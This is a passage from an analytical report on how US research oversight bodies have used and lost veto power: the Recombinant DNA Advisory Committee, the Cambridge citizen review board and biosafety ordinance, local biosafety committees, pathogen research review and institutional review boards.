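The Institute of Medicine attributed part of the delay to the researchers, who were reluctant to share safety data because they feared that doing so would hurt their chances of publication. The committee could get the data because the trial needed its approval to start. Rifkin then sued over the adequacy of the review, NIH settled, and the team treated its first patient in May 1989.

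In both the Berkeley and Rosenberg cases, the director was more cautious than the majority of the committee. In each case, a narrow vote to approve led to a smaller experiment or more data, and then to a near-unanimous vote to approve. The committee could also send a protocol back itself, as it did in 1995 when it voted 16 to 0 to defer a trial in brain-tumour patients. The investigator submitted an experimental design that a reviewer accepted, and then a revised protocol for the December meeting, according to the Federal Register (1995). Because the committee usually objected by asking for changes, a refusal rate would not capture most of this influence.

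### Too many protocols and too many reviewers

Gene transfer trials multiplied in the early 1990s, and many resembled trials the committee had already approved. Researchers also needed permission from the FDA, a local biosafety committee and an institutional review board. A trial at several hospitals might need permission from several biosafety committees and review boards.

NIH responded by cutting the number of full reviews. In 1993 it let members review single-patient cases in writing between meetings, and in 1994 it created a faster route for familiar kinds of trial. The head of Viagene, a gene therapy company, expected reviews to take considerably less time, according to BioCentury's *Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee regulatory update* (1994).

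The largest change came in 1995, when NIH and the FDA agreed that only the FDA would review protocols that contained nothing novel. The committee itself voted for this. It had approved 113 protocols by then, and more than 1,000 patients had enrolled in trials worldwide. Over the following year, only six of 36 new submissions needed the committee's approval, and five of those six had entered the system before the change. NIH cancelled two of the committee's meetings in 1996 for lack of novel protocols.

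In July 1996 the NIH director, Harold Varmus, proposed to abolish the committee and replace it with a smaller advisory group and a series of policy conferences. He argued in NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research* (1996) that the feared harms had not appeared, that the FDA had built up its own expertise, and that only the FDA had authority from Congress to approve the trials. He also thought it was a problem for a funder of science to approve trials mainly on safety grounds, because people might take approval as a sign that the science was good.

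This went beyond the advice Varmus had received. In 1995, a panel he had appointed concluded that the committee should no longer review every protocol, only those that raised special concerns.

### Who wanted the veto to end

NIH received 71 written comments. Of those that took a position on abolition, 41 opposed it and 20 supported it, and Varmus gave way on that point. Opinion on the approval power was almost evenly divided overall, but not within each group, as a second notice, *Recombinant DNA Research* (November 1996), recorded:

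| Group | For ending the committee's approval power | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | 11 | 0 |
| Academia | 7 | 7 |
| Scientific societies | 4 | 1 |
| Current and former committee members | 4 | 5 |
| Ethicists | 2 | 4 |
| Private citizens | 2 | 7 |
| Patient groups | 0 | 2 |
| Consumer groups | 0 | 4 |
| All comments | 23 | 24 |

The counts for each group add up to more than the totals, perhaps because NIH counted some comments under two headings. Even so, all the industry comments supported the change, and no patient or consumer group did. Supporters said that a second federal approval wasted public money. Opponents replied that the FDA did not routinely weigh moral questions and could ignore a committee that had lost its vote.

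Varmus kept the committee but cut it from 25 members to 15 and ended its power to approve trials. The members accepted these changes in December 1996 by 12 votes to none, with two abstentions, and they took effect in October 1997, according to NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research* (1997). NIH linked the changes to the vice president's campaign to remove duplication from government.

After the committee lost the power to refuse a trial, it kept some power to delay one. Institutions with NIH funding still had to submit every gene transfer protocol, and researchers had to complete the review process. Members could pick out unusual protocols for public discussion. Their recommendations were not binding, but local boards often relied on them. *Future Oversight of Recombinant DNA Research* (Gostin, Altevogt and Pope, 2014) described the committee as "technically advisory" but in practice a prerequisite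 for research.

### Jesse Gelsinger's death

Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with a rare metabolic disorder, died in 1999 during a gene transfer trial at the University of Pennsylvania. The committee had lost its approval power less than two years earlier, but it had approved this trial before then. Investigators later found violations that the members had not known about when they approved it.

Most of the failures occurred after approval. Investigations found shortcomings in how researchers reported serious side effects, how the FDA shared information with NIH and the committee, and how conflicts of interest were handled. Many researchers on other trials had also been sending the required reports of harm to the FDA but not to NIH. Restoring the committee's veto would not have solved this problem, because approval in advance could not protect patients from later dangers that the committee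 never heard about.

NIH did not restore the committee's veto. The agency's *Enhancing the Protection of Human Subjects in Gene Transfer Research* (2000) covered protocol review and the reporting of harm. That year NIH moved the committee's public review ahead of the local boards' decisions so that the boards could use its advice. In 2004 NIH and the FDA opened a shared database of trials and side effects. Congress held hearings but passed no law.

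### The end of protocol review

The share of protocols the committee chose for public discussion meanwhile fell from 100% in 1992 to 37% in 2002 and 20% in 2012. *Overhaul Recommended for Gene-Therapy Review* (Check Hayden, 2013) reports that researchers asked for an outside review of the arrangement. NIH commissioned one from the Institute of Medicine.

In December 2013 the Institute's panel recommended public review of a protocol only if other regulators could not review it adequately and it met one of three conditions: it used a gene, carrier or delivery method new to humans; its safety data came from an unproven kind of laboratory or animal model; or it might have toxic effects that were not widely known. Under its proposal, the NIH director could still select other protocols that raised serious social or ethical concerns.

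The panel also wanted the NIH director, not the committee, to select the cases. It objected to a "self-perpetuating body" that both chose the protocols and reviewed them. The worry was reasonable, since the committee had an interest in finding work for itself, but the change removed the committee's power to start a review that the director did not want. Francis Collins, then the director, accepted the recommendations on protocol review in May 2014 (NIH 2014).

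Gostin and colleagues argued that review of individual protocols caused significant delay and rarely added anything to what other regulators did. They also pointed out that gene transfer was no longer unusual, since nanotechnology and brain research raised equally hard questions but had no special committee. The Institute's panel suggested that NIH consider broader oversight of emerging technologies, modelled on the committee's best features.

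One of those features was openness. The committee was the only body that examined protocols in public, since the FDA, the review boards and the biosafety committees all did so in private. When NIH moved to end the committee's role altogether in 2018, opponents published a letter in *Science* entitled *Protect NIH's DNA advisory committee*. The signatories included people from medical schools, a centre for clinical ethics and a divinity school. NIH went ahead in April 2019, when it stopped registering new gene transfer protocols and no longer convened the committee to review them (NIH, 2019).

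### A veto retired, or a committee stripped of power

On the favourable reading, the committee held a temporary veto, which NIH retired as knowledge grew. The order of events fits this reading well. After years of experience in each case, NIH relaxed its rules on laboratory work from 1979, left the review of outdoor releases to other agencies in 1991 and stopped reviewing routine gene transfer trials in 1995. The committee's own members voted for the later steps.

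The government also kept a veto over gene transfer. The FDA must clear every such trial, including those that private companies pay for, so moving the veto to the FDA closed the gap that NIH's reliance on grants had left. The Institute of Medicine records that the FDA used this power in 2003, when it temporarily halted trials that used one type of virus to carry genes into blood stem cells. The default became more favourable to researchers, however. A trial may now begin 30 days after the FDA receives the application unless the agency puts it on hold, whereas under the old system it had to wait for approval.

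The other reading is that researchers and companies gradually weakened the committee. Industry supported ending the committee's approval power, with no recorded dissent. Varmus went further than his advisers had proposed, and researchers requested the review that led to the final cuts. The public lost an open discussion of ethics before a trial began, which the FDA did not replace.

The favourable reading explains more. A captured committee is unlikely to have demanded safety data that researchers were reluctant to share, and by 1996 the RAC had few novel trials left to judge. Industry pressure probably affected when the RAC lost its approval power, and may explain why Varmus ended that power even for novel protocols, where the argument from experience was weakest. The comments alone don't show how much this pressure mattered, because companies would have wanted to end the review whether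 or not it was useful.

Whatever his motives, Varmus faced few obstacles, because the committee's power came from guidelines that the NIH director could amend after a notice and a period for comment. Public opposition saved the committee's name and its meetings, but not its approval power.

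## Cambridge's citizen board, local biosafety committees and pathogen research

NIH could impose its rules on recombinant DNA research only at institutions that took its money, but Massachusetts law let local governments prevent anything that might injure public health, whoever was paying for it. In 1976 Cambridge, the home of Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), used this power to control the research. The city council asked a group of residents, none of whom did such research, whether the work should go ahead.

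### The hearings and the moratorium

Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for recombinant DNA experiments at P3, the second strictest of the four levels of physical containment in the national guidelines. A P3 laboratory restricts entry and keeps its air pressure low so that air does not leak out. Some of Harvard's own biologists objected. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) reports that the university had advertised a public meeting about the construction in a local newspaper's classified pages without mentioning recombinant DNA. In June 1976 another newspaper, the *Boston Phoenix*, put the dispute on its cover, and Cambridge's mayor, Alfred Vellucci, called hearings. Vellucci had feuded with Harvard for years and had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard for parking.

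The council heard scientists on both sides on 23 June and 7 July, before overflowing audiences. At the second hearing it voted 5 to 4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976). Scheffler says the moratorium covered all recombinant DNA work. The 1976 account is more convincing on this point, because Science for the People, a group of left-wing scientists, wanted a wider ban and complained that Harvard and MIT were continuing lower-level experiments.

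The council later extended the moratorium by three months and then by another 30 days. Harvard and MIT agreed to the pause at the council's request, according to Time's *Doomsday*, so nobody tested whether the council could have enforced it. The pause delayed little of their research because their P3 laboratories were unfinished. The Harvard Crimson reported that MIT's were not ready until late December 1976 and that Harvard expected to finish its own the following summer.

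### A board without partisans

The council left the choice of a review board to the city manager, James Sullivan. In a letter to the council on 6 August, Sullivan (1976) explained why he had rejected two obvious designs. A board of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens would have split into camps competing for the neutral votes. A board of scientists would have been hard to fill with neutral members, since the dispute had begun among scientists.

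Sullivan instead named nine residents from different parts of the city. They included two physicians, a nurse, a structural engineer, a businessman who had been mayor, a former councillor and a nun who worked for a local hospital. The screening was imperfect, because another member, Sheldon Krimsky of Tufts University, was, according to Scheffler, aligned with Science for the People. Later accounts often give the board eight members, probably because the first chair, the city's acting health commissioner, gave up his vote over a possible conflict of interest. Daniel Hayes, the former mayor, took over as chair.

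The board could only advise. Sullivan asked it to consider whether P3 research might harm public health in Cambridge and to report to the health commissioner. It could ask Harvard and MIT for laboratory plans and safety reports and, if Sullivan agreed, hire consultants. It could not force anyone to testify or to stop an experiment.

The citizen board heard 75 hours of testimony over more than four months, in open and closed sessions, from witnesses ranging from NIH officials to laboratory technicians (Park and Thacher, *Dealing With Experts*, 1977). According to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*, at least 35 people testified, and the members deliberated for another 25 hours. They worked much like a jury and cross-examined experts on both sides. Scheffler writes that they wanted proof "beyond all reasonable doubt" that the research was safe.

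If they had applied that standard literally, they would have rejected the research, since Krimsky thought many of the scientists' assurances lacked hard evidence. But in December 1976 the board unanimously recommended allowing P3 experiments under rules stricter than NIH's. Laboratories would have to write safety manuals, train their staff, test their organisms for resistance to common antibiotics and try to detect any organisms surviving in workers' intestines. The board also wanted a permanent city committee to oversee the research.

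Its most disputed condition was that every P3 experiment use EK2 organisms, a weakened strain of bacteria that rarely survives outside a laboratory. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist who supported the research, said that this would be safe enough even for P4 experiments. According to Dalton's *DNA, Eventually*, Hayes replied that NIH might later move some P4 experiments down to P3, and that the extra precaution would be only a small burden on researchers.

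Park and Thacher, writing in Science for the People's magazine, credited the board's independence partly to the way Sullivan had chosen it and partly to the dissenting scientists who lived nearby. Laypeople can question an expert far more effectively when another expert has told them where the argument is weak, and few cities have as many biologists as Cambridge. Park and Thacher regretted that the board had considered only safety and not who would gain from the technology. The board said that the wider ethical questions were outside its assignment.

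### From recommendations to law

The council met on 7 February 1977 to turn the recommendations into an ordinance. Vellucci proposed to ban all the research and lost. Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research* reports that he then joined a 9 to 0 vote for the board's conditions but filed an affidavit to record his opposition. Barbara Ackermann, the councillor who had steered the conditions through, argued that a ban would only drive scientists to work in their basements in a neighbouring town.

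The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) prohibited anything riskier than a P3 experiment with EK2 organisms. It set a fine of $200 a day for violations and created the Cambridge Biohazards Committee, whose appointed members the city manager chose. The committee began mainly as a monitor and adviser. It acquired a general veto only later, and the text of the City of Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA Technology* (1993) gives it one over every permit:

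| Body | 1977 ordinance | 1993 code |
|---|---|---|
| City council | Makes the rules and can ban research | Makes the rules and can ban research |
| Citizen review board | Recommended the conditions | No role |
| Biohazards Committee, later renamed the Biosafety Committee | Checks proposals against the rules and must approve experiments that NIH has moved to a lower containment level | Must approve every permit |
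| Health commissioner | Can close a facility that breaks the rules | Issues permits and can close a laboratory at once if it poses a severe threat |

The city's conditions restricted research. David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate at MIT, complained to the university's provost that the city forbade experiments that NIH allowed. Walter Gilbert of Harvard, who feared delays under the city's rules, took important gene-cloning experiments to a British biological warfare laboratory. The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA* reported that Harvard pressed Congress for federal control of safety standards. A federal law could have overridden the city, but Congress passed none. In the 1980s the state's highest court strengthened the city's position in a case about toxic chemicals. It held that federal law did not displace stricter local health rules and that a health authority did not have to give reasons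 for adopting them.

Neglect damaged the city's oversight more than Harvard's lobbying did. In 1978 the council passed another ordinance that accidentally repealed the recombinant DNA rules. By the spring of 1979 the Biohazards Committee had lost so many members that, according to its chair, no properly constituted committee would remain to enforce anything. Scheffler found that nobody noticed the repeal until 1980, when the biotechnology company Biogen wrote to ask about opening a laboratory. Harvard and MIT still had to follow NIH's guidelines, but a private company could apparently have started work without anyone's permission.

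### The permit system and the biotechnology industry

Biogen asked for rules instead and helped to write them. It agreed to sterilise its waste, accept inspections and help pay for them. It refused to have its permit reviewed every year, because the city might then shut a plant that had cost millions of dollars to build. In April 1981 the council voted eight to one, with Vellucci against, to pass a revised ordinance that replaced the yearly review with a yearly inspection.

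The 1993 code brought back annual renewal but kept most of this protection. The commissioner can refuse to renew a permit only after a hearing, and only if both the commissioner and the committee find that the holder has materially broken the rules. In 1977 one councillor had warned of a conflict of interest if Harvard and MIT paid for the committee that regulated them. Under the code, permit holders do now pay for its staff and consultants, though the city still appoints its members.

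The committee still issues the permits. According to the Cambridge Public Health Department's *Laboratory Biosafety*, every new applicant must present its plans to the committee, and the system now also covers dangerous germs without genetic alterations.

City officials have long argued that the rules attracted companies, and they usually cite growth as evidence. *Local recombinant DNA ordinance* (Lipson and Chalfen, 2000) reports that the city had more than 40 recombinant DNA firms by 2000, and Cambridge Day (2026) reports that 130 biotechnology companies held permits by June 2026. Growth alone is weak evidence, since companies also wanted to be near Harvard and MIT. The officials also have a stake in the answer, as Sam Lipson, who provided the figure of 130, chairs the committee.

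Biogen's internal papers are better evidence because its executives were not writing for the public. They show that being close to the universities mattered most. The company's American scientific advisers insisted on it, even though an investor had warned that the city's committee would limit what Biogen could do. But Biogen's finance chief also preferred Cambridge to nearby towns because "the battle […] has been fought" there. Neighbouring Malden had no settled rules, and its officials were uneasy about the work.

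Another company, the Genetics Institute, learned the same lesson after more setbacks. It first chose a building in Somerville, which had no recombinant DNA ordinance. About 200 residents came to discuss the plan in early 1981. The city would not issue a permit, and the company gave up on the site. It then turned to Boston, where hundreds of people attended hearings and the council wrote new rules. In 1982 it settled in Cambridge, partly because its Boston site had no room for manufacturing. Banks and landlords later asked the Cambridge committee for proof that it had approved a biotechnology company before they would commit to a deal.

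However, in 1982 the *New York Times* attributed the industry's faster early growth in California to looser regulation. Berkeley adopted the same ordinance as Cambridge, but Lowe and Feldman (2008) found in *Constructing entrepreneurial advantage* that scientists and entrepreneurs there came to see it in the opposite way. Lowe and Feldman credit the difference to how each city involved and educated its citizens. The wording of the Cambridge ordinance therefore cannot explain the boom.

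One can still argue, more narrowly, that the universities drew companies to the area and that settled rules made Cambridge a safer choice than neighboring towns. A company that has to build an expensive laboratory may prefer a committee with known powers to having no committee and risking a public fight that could end in a ban.

The city's enthusiasm also created a risk of capture. When Sullivan revived the committee in 1980, he told it "not to obstruct" biotechnology companies. The chief executive of the Genetics Institute recalled that before a public hearing on the company's new site, Vellucci privately promised to "roast" the company but said he wanted it in Cambridge for the jobs and taxes. The conditions on waste and inspections suggest that the city did not simply give the companies what they wanted, but by then the city had its own reasons to approve them.

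### Institutional biosafety committees

Most American laboratories answer to an institutional biosafety committee rather than a city one. It reviews work with recombinant or synthetic genetic material. *Innovation in biosafety oversight* explains that where NIH's guidelines apply, this work needs the committee's approval, whoever pays for it. That gives the committee a veto, but the university that wants the research also sets up the committee.

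Membership rules modestly limit the institution's influence over its committee. A committee needs at least five members with suitable expertise, including at least two from outside the institution to represent the local community, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. Cambridge also requires a city health board to approve at least one community member, and every committee to send its minutes to the city. The board's approval matters because an outsider chosen by the university may be just as conscientious but owes the seat to the university.

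Until 2025, outsiders had no easy way to judge how strictly the committees worked. According to an NIH notice, the agency began that year to publish the names and roles of all committee members, and told institutions to post the minutes of every meeting held from 1 June. Minutes can show whether members asked hard questions or demanded changes. They are less useful for judging what happens in the laboratory afterwards, which is why Cambridge also has a right to inspect.

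In September 2025 NIH (2025) began a wider reform, the Biosafety Modernization Initiative. Many of the proposals would shift decisions from NIH to the local committees. According to a summary by NIH (2026), participants at a webinar for biosafety programme administrators discussed letting committees decide on site without consulting the agency. Slides from NIH's *Biosafety Modernization Initiative Listening Session 6* (2026) listed either NIH or the local committee as the approver of requests to lower a project's containment from biosafety level 2 to level 1, the least strict.

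NIH published a draft policy on 19 August 2026 and took comments until 19 October, according to Granted's *NIH Wants to Retire the Rulebook Biology Has Used Since 1976* (2026). The draft would extend oversight to all biological hazards, including germs that nobody has engineered. According to a summary by the training provider CITI Program, it would also reduce paperwork for some low-risk research and strengthen the local committees.

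The case for local decisions is that committee members know the laboratory and can act quickly, leaving NIH's staff free to concentrate on the riskiest work. The objection is that a university committee would more often have the last word on projects that bring the university money and prestige. That is easier to accept if the committee's minutes are public and people read them.

Cambridge's 1993 code provides for a change of this kind. If NIH abolishes its guidelines, the last version stays in force in the city. If NIH amends them, the health commissioner has 60 days to act before the amendments take effect locally. The rules that the city's laboratories follow could therefore depend on whether the new policy counts as an amendment or an abolition.

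### Federal review of dangerous pathogen research

Local committees also review some of the experiments that most worry biosecurity specialists, those that might make a germ spread more easily or cause worse disease. A mistake in such an experiment could harm people far beyond the university and its neighbours. From 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services, NIH's parent department, separately reviewed proposals involving enhanced potential pandemic pathogens, which are germs that could cause a pandemic and that researchers have made more transmissible or more harmful.

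The reviewers considered whether a project was acceptable to fund. A refusal would have withheld federal money without making the experiment illegal. The department's rules called for reviewers with expertise in law, ethics and public health as well as science and security. Although White House guidance had asked for as much transparency as possible, the department did not say who took part or publish its reasons, which *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation* criticized in 2020. NIH, by contrast, names the members of the panels that review ordinary grant applications.

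The 2020 critics wanted the department to identify the reviewers and publish its assessment of each project's risks and benefits. They conceded that the reviewers might not be able to match the independence of those who judge ordinary grants. Some secrecy is defensible, because a detailed account of why an experiment is dangerous could help someone repeat it. But that is a much stronger reason to withhold technical details than to withhold the reviewers' names. Without the names, outsiders could not check whether the panel had the ethicists and lawyers that the rules called for, or whether its members had a stake in the work.

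A later policy, which also covered research that people could misuse to cause harm, gave universities more of the work. Each institution had to name a contact for the funding agency and have its own review body, which could be its biosafety committee. According to COGR, an association of research universities, NIH applied the policy to all the research it funded but only encouraged institutions to extend it to privately funded projects. The recombinant DNA guidelines do cover privately funded projects at institutions that receive NIH funding, so a privately funded experiment to make a virus more dangerous could fall outside the pathogen policy and still need a biosafety committee's approval.

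An executive order in May 2025 changed federal policy again. According to a University of Maine notice to its researchers, NIH issued requirements the next month for reporting, suspending or ending what it called "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning experiments that give a germ new or stronger harmful abilities. Under these requirements scientists may have to stop a project already under way, whereas the 2017 review concerned whether to fund one. The agency that funds the research still supervises it, mainly through grants.

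## Institutional review boards for research on people

Institutional review boards (IRBs) hold the most widespread veto over research. In the United States, about 2,300 IRBs review federally funded or regulated studies of people. Many of their members are unpaid professors and doctors, but a board can stop a study even if the president of its university wants it to go ahead.

### From research scandals to the 1974 Act

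The government built this system piece by piece between 1962 and 1991, largely in response to disclosures of dangerous or controversial experiments, according to GAO's *Protecting Human Research Subjects*. In 1963, for example, doctors at a Brooklyn hospital injected live cancer cells into elderly patients without telling them what the injections contained. In February 1966 the US Public Health Service announced that it would fund research on people only if a committee of the researcher's colleagues had reviewed the risks and the plans for obtaining consent. That June Henry Beecher, a Harvard anaesthetist, published 22 examples of studies he considered unethical, many of them from leading institutions.

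The new policy did not stop the Public Health Service's own study at Tuskegee, Alabama. Since 1932 its doctors had followed hundreds of African American men, some of whom had syphilis, to record how the disease progressed. Penicillin was the standard treatment by 1943, but the researchers did not offer it to the infected men until the Associated Press exposed the study in 1972. In 1969 a panel of doctors had considered whether to end the study and advised continuing it.

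Congress responded with the National Research Act of 1974. The Act required any institution that applied to the federal health department for money for biomedical or behavioural research on people to set up a board to review that research, as GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) explains. It also created a national commission, which published the Belmont Report in 1979. The report's three principles, which still underlie the rules, are to respect people's choices, protect them from harm, and share the burdens and benefits of research fairly.

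### A refusal that the institution cannot reverse

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and 19 other federal departments and agencies follow shared regulations called the Common Rule. According to HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), a review board can approve a study, require changes or refuse it. The board must have at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no other tie to the institution. To approve a study that poses more than minimal risk, a majority of the members must meet, and most of those present must vote in favour.

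The board's power continues after approval. It must review riskier studies again at least once a year. Under the federal regulation *Suspension or termination of IRB approval of research* (eCFR), it can also suspend or end approval if researchers ignore its requirements or participants suffer unexpected serious harm.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Review by Institution*, officials at an institution may reject a study that a board has approved, but they may not approve a study that no board has approved. The NIH director had more freedom with the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee because he made the final decision himself. The Common Rule gives nobody the power to reverse an IRB's refusal on appeal, but the head of a federal department can waive the rules for a particular study or type of study if the alternative arrangements respect the Belmont principles.

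The rules also limit the veto. A single experienced member can approve a low-risk study, but only the full board can refuse one. A board that refuses a study must give written reasons and let the researcher respond. Boards are also supposed to ignore the long-range effects of applying a study's findings, such as effects on public policy. An IRB therefore protects the people in the experiment but has no mandate to protect others whom the resulting technology might later affect.

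The biggest loophole is that the rules require approval from a board but don't specify which one. An institution may use its own board or an outside one, and a company running a trial can usually choose its board.

### Research that escapes review

The Common Rule applies to federally funded research. The FDA has similar rules, set out in the eCFR's *Institutional Review Boards*, for trials of drugs, medical devices and other products it regulates, whoever pays for them. Research that involves neither federal money nor an FDA-regulated product can fall outside both. GAO gives the example of a private organisation paying to test a new surgical technique. Many universities choose to apply the Common Rule to all their research, but a private clinic or a software company does not have to.

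The Common Rule also excludes some activities from its definition of research. These include journalism, biography and oral history when they focus on the particular people they describe, as well as public health surveillance, criminal investigations and the operational work of intelligence and defence agencies.

Other studies count as research but are exempt. They include ordinary comparisons of teaching methods, taste tests of wholesome food, and most surveys and interviews with adults if the answers are anonymous or could not seriously harm the person who gave them. Brief, harmless behavioural experiments on adults, such as online games, are also exempt if the participants agree in advance. If the experiment involves deception, the participants must have agreed to be misled. HHS advises institutions not to let researchers decide whether their own work is exempt.

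### How boards decide

Nobody knows how often American boards refuse a study. When a board registers with the government, it reports roughly how many active studies it has reviewed and what kinds of product they involve, but not how many it turned down or changed. Even the totals are unreliable. GAO found that one organisation had entered the combined total of its eight boards for each of them. Refusals are probably rare, since an IRB, like the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, can usually get what it wants by asking for changes.

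Studies that compare several boards' responses to the same plan are more informative. For a 1982 article, Jerry Goldman and Martin Katz sent three deliberately flawed research plans to boards at major medical centres and found that the boards applied ethical and scientific standards inconsistently. Lee Green and colleagues (2006) sought approval for an observational study at 43 clinics run by the Department of Veterans Affairs. The responses ranged from exempting the study to rejecting it, and getting through the reviews took about 4,680 hours of staff time over 19 months. Some local variation is defensible because clinics serve different patients, but the risk of an observational study can hardly vary enough to justify both exemption and rejection.

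Kutz (2009), in *Human Subjects Research*, told Congress how undercover GAO investigators had compared three commercial boards by sending them a research plan for a fictitious device. The device was supposed to help women heal after surgery, and it matched several of the FDA's own examples of products that pose a significant risk. The investigators also made up a company to manufacture it and a researcher with a forged medical licence, and they falsely told the boards that the FDA had already cleared the device for sale.

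None of the three boards questioned the forged licence. One asked for a consent form written at a fifth-grade reading level, then approved the trial by seven votes to none and described the device in its minutes as "probably very safe". The other two raised so many questions that the investigators, who had no medical training, gave up. One wanted the results of the animal tests mentioned in the plan, and the other wanted the diagram on which the surgeon would record incisions. A member of one of these two boards later called the plan the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board".

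ProPublica's *Reports Show Weaknesses in Oversight of Clinical Trials* identified Coast IRB, of Colorado, as the board that approved the trial. Coast admitted its mistake and promised reforms. It agreed to stop reviewing new FDA-regulated studies and later closed.

A sample of three cannot show how common such failures are, and GAO had picked boards that demanded relatively little initial paperwork, which may have skewed the sample towards lax ones. In the system's favour, two of the boards recognised a dangerous plan from documents alone and refused it. More worryingly, a determined applicant needed only one approval, and the rules did not require the company to tell the approving board what the others had thought.

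The investigators also set up a fake board, with a website, a mailbox and advertisements promising "Fast Approval!" A real company sent the board its plans to add a clinic to a trial involving invasive surgery, and five others asked about its services. The board could have let the surgery begin without registering with any federal agency, because the trial was privately funded and involved no FDA-regulated product. It registered with HHS anyway, and HHS then approved the fake device company's application to use it as a reviewer, which allowed the company to apply for federal research money. Three HHS employees handled about 300 board registrations and 300 such applications a month, and officials told GAO that checking them more closely would not be worthwhile even with more staff.

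### Commercial boards and their clients

Boards with no tie to the institutions they serve, which GAO calls independent, have existed since 1968. The FDA helped create a market for them in 1981 when it required review of trials that doctors ran from private offices. Later, federal agencies encouraged and then often required a single board to review a study at several sites. This reduced the kind of duplication that Green and colleagues had faced, but it also sent more work to commercial boards, which had experience reviewing for many sites at once. And if the chosen board misses a danger, there may be no second board to notice it.

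GAO found that independent boards, which made up about 2% of all boards, reviewed 25% of the drug research in an FDA database in 2012 and 48% in 2021. University boards reviewed 42% in 2021. FDA officials warned that the pandemic had disrupted research at universities and hospitals, so the last figures may exaggerate the shift. Two companies backed by private equity, WCG and Advarra, accounted for about 92% of the independent boards' share, or roughly 44% of drug research in the database. Both had grown by merging with or buying smaller competitors.

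Speed is a large part of what these companies sell. In GAO's small sample, two independent boards took about three weeks to give final approval, while two boards at research institutions took about 18 weeks. Independent boards often meet at least weekly and can pay their members. University boards rely mostly on volunteers and may also try to improve a study's design, which takes longer and isn't always needed to protect anyone.

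Three experts told GAO that for-profit boards may be more inclined to approve a study, and to do so quickly, to satisfy a client. Even if a drug company doesn't demand approval and pays the same fee for a refusal, it can take its next trial elsewhere if it finds the board too strict. Two firms dominate the market, which limits clients' choice but also means each firm has more to lose if a large client leaves. In 2002 the FDA considered requiring researchers to tell any new board about earlier reviews of the same study, which would have made it harder to shop for approval. It dropped the idea in 2006 because it found too little evidence of a problem to justify a rule.

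Three senators had asked GAO to investigate. When GAO published its findings, Senator Warren's office (2023) blamed the private equity takeover for worsening conflicts of interest and gaps in oversight.

The companies respond that they keep their business operations separate from the boards' decisions. Federal rules bar members with a conflict of interest from reviewing a study but do not require boards to manage the conflicts of the organisations that run them. The independent boards in GAO's sample had adopted their own precautions. Several kept sales staff off the board, and some barred members from owning shares in the company or kept investors from seeing which studies were under review. Defenders also told GAO that private equity had paid for better training and more professional staff. All the major independent boards are accredited, but the accrediting body's inspectors examine policies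 and interview staff without auditing the boards' decisions.

Universities also have conflicts of interest, because part of their income comes from research grants. In a 2015 survey of board members at academic institutions, a quarter of those who reported a conflict of interest said they had voted on a study it affected. The case against commercial boards therefore depends on how they compare with university boards, and no one has shown that they approve more dangerous studies. The strongest reason for concern is that so much research now depends on a few firms whose decisions outsiders rarely examine.

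### Few inspections and no measure of success

Two federal bodies, the FDA and HHS's Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), inspect the boards. GAO counted their inspections from fiscal year 2010 through 2021. Both oversee many of the boards, so the first column below counts some boards twice.

| Inspector | Boards overseen in 2021 | Inspections, 2010 to 2021 | Average per year | Boards it restricted |
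|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA | 1,481 | 1,599 | 133 | 8 |
| OHRP | 2,149 | 88 | 7 | 0 |

Each year, the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) inspected fewer than 1% of the boards it oversees. Its officials said their inspections go deeper than the FDA's, because a team of eight to ten people examines an institution's whole system for protecting participants and watches the board at work. But OHRP had about 21 employees, only three or four of whom worked on compliance. It carried out its first routine inspection of an independent board in 2022 and found violations.

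The FDA found serious violations in 4% of its inspections overall and in 7% of those at independent (commercial) boards. This is weak evidence that these boards are worse, because the FDA's letters to boards most often concerned poor minutes and missing written procedures, and a board can keep good records while making bad decisions.

The FDA has since changed its inspection priorities, according to GAO. The FDA found that independent boards reviewed about half of the research it regulates but made up less than 5% of the boards it selected for inspection. That share was in line with how few independent boards there are, but low given the number of patients at stake. The FDA now plans to inspect the busiest independent boards at least once every five years. OHRP told GAO in December 2025 that staff cuts were slowing its improvements.

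Neither agency has measured whether boards protect people, though the HHS inspector general called for such work in 1998 and a presidential commission did in 2011. Boards' effectiveness is hard to measure because a death during a trial may have nothing to do with the board's review, and a trial without injuries might have been just as safe without the review. Researchers have suggested sending boards mock studies, auditing their meetings and surveying participants, but none of these methods is widely used. HHS held meetings on the subject in 2023 and 2024 but introduced no new measure. GAO still marked its recommendation as implemented, because it had asked HHS to consult people and to adopt new approaches only "as appropriate".

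### The case that boards do more harm than good

Some critics think the boards are too strict, at least with some researchers. Carl Schneider, a law professor at the University of Michigan, argued in *The Censor's Hand* (2015) that the system should be abolished. In his view, research seldom hurts anyone, while review delays or prevents studies that would save lives. He also objected that boards apply vague standards in private and give researchers no real way to appeal. Since much research consists of asking questions and publishing the answers, he regarded prior approval as a form of censorship.

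Schneider's argument is strongest for useful research that carries little risk. In the mid-2000s Peter Pronovost of Johns Hopkins University and hospitals in Michigan tested a checklist of standard precautions, such as washing hands, to help intensive care staff avoid infections when inserting catheters. Infections fell sharply. In 2007 OHRP concluded that the project had needed a full review, and the hospitals stopped collecting data. After public protests, OHRP allowed the work to resume the following year. The interruption probably protected no one, since the precautions were already standard.

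Zachary Schrag, a historian at George Mason University, made a narrower complaint in *Ethical Imperialism* (2010). He traced how officials had extended rules written for medicine to the social sciences with little evidence of harm, and had barely consulted the scholars affected. A doctor should never injure a patient for the sake of knowledge, but a historian or political scientist may have good reason to publish something that embarrasses the person interviewed. A board that insists on minimising harm could protect officials from scrutiny. The government has since conceded part of this argument. The revised Common Rule excludes oral history and much other scholarship that focuses on particular people, and exempts more low-risk studies from review.

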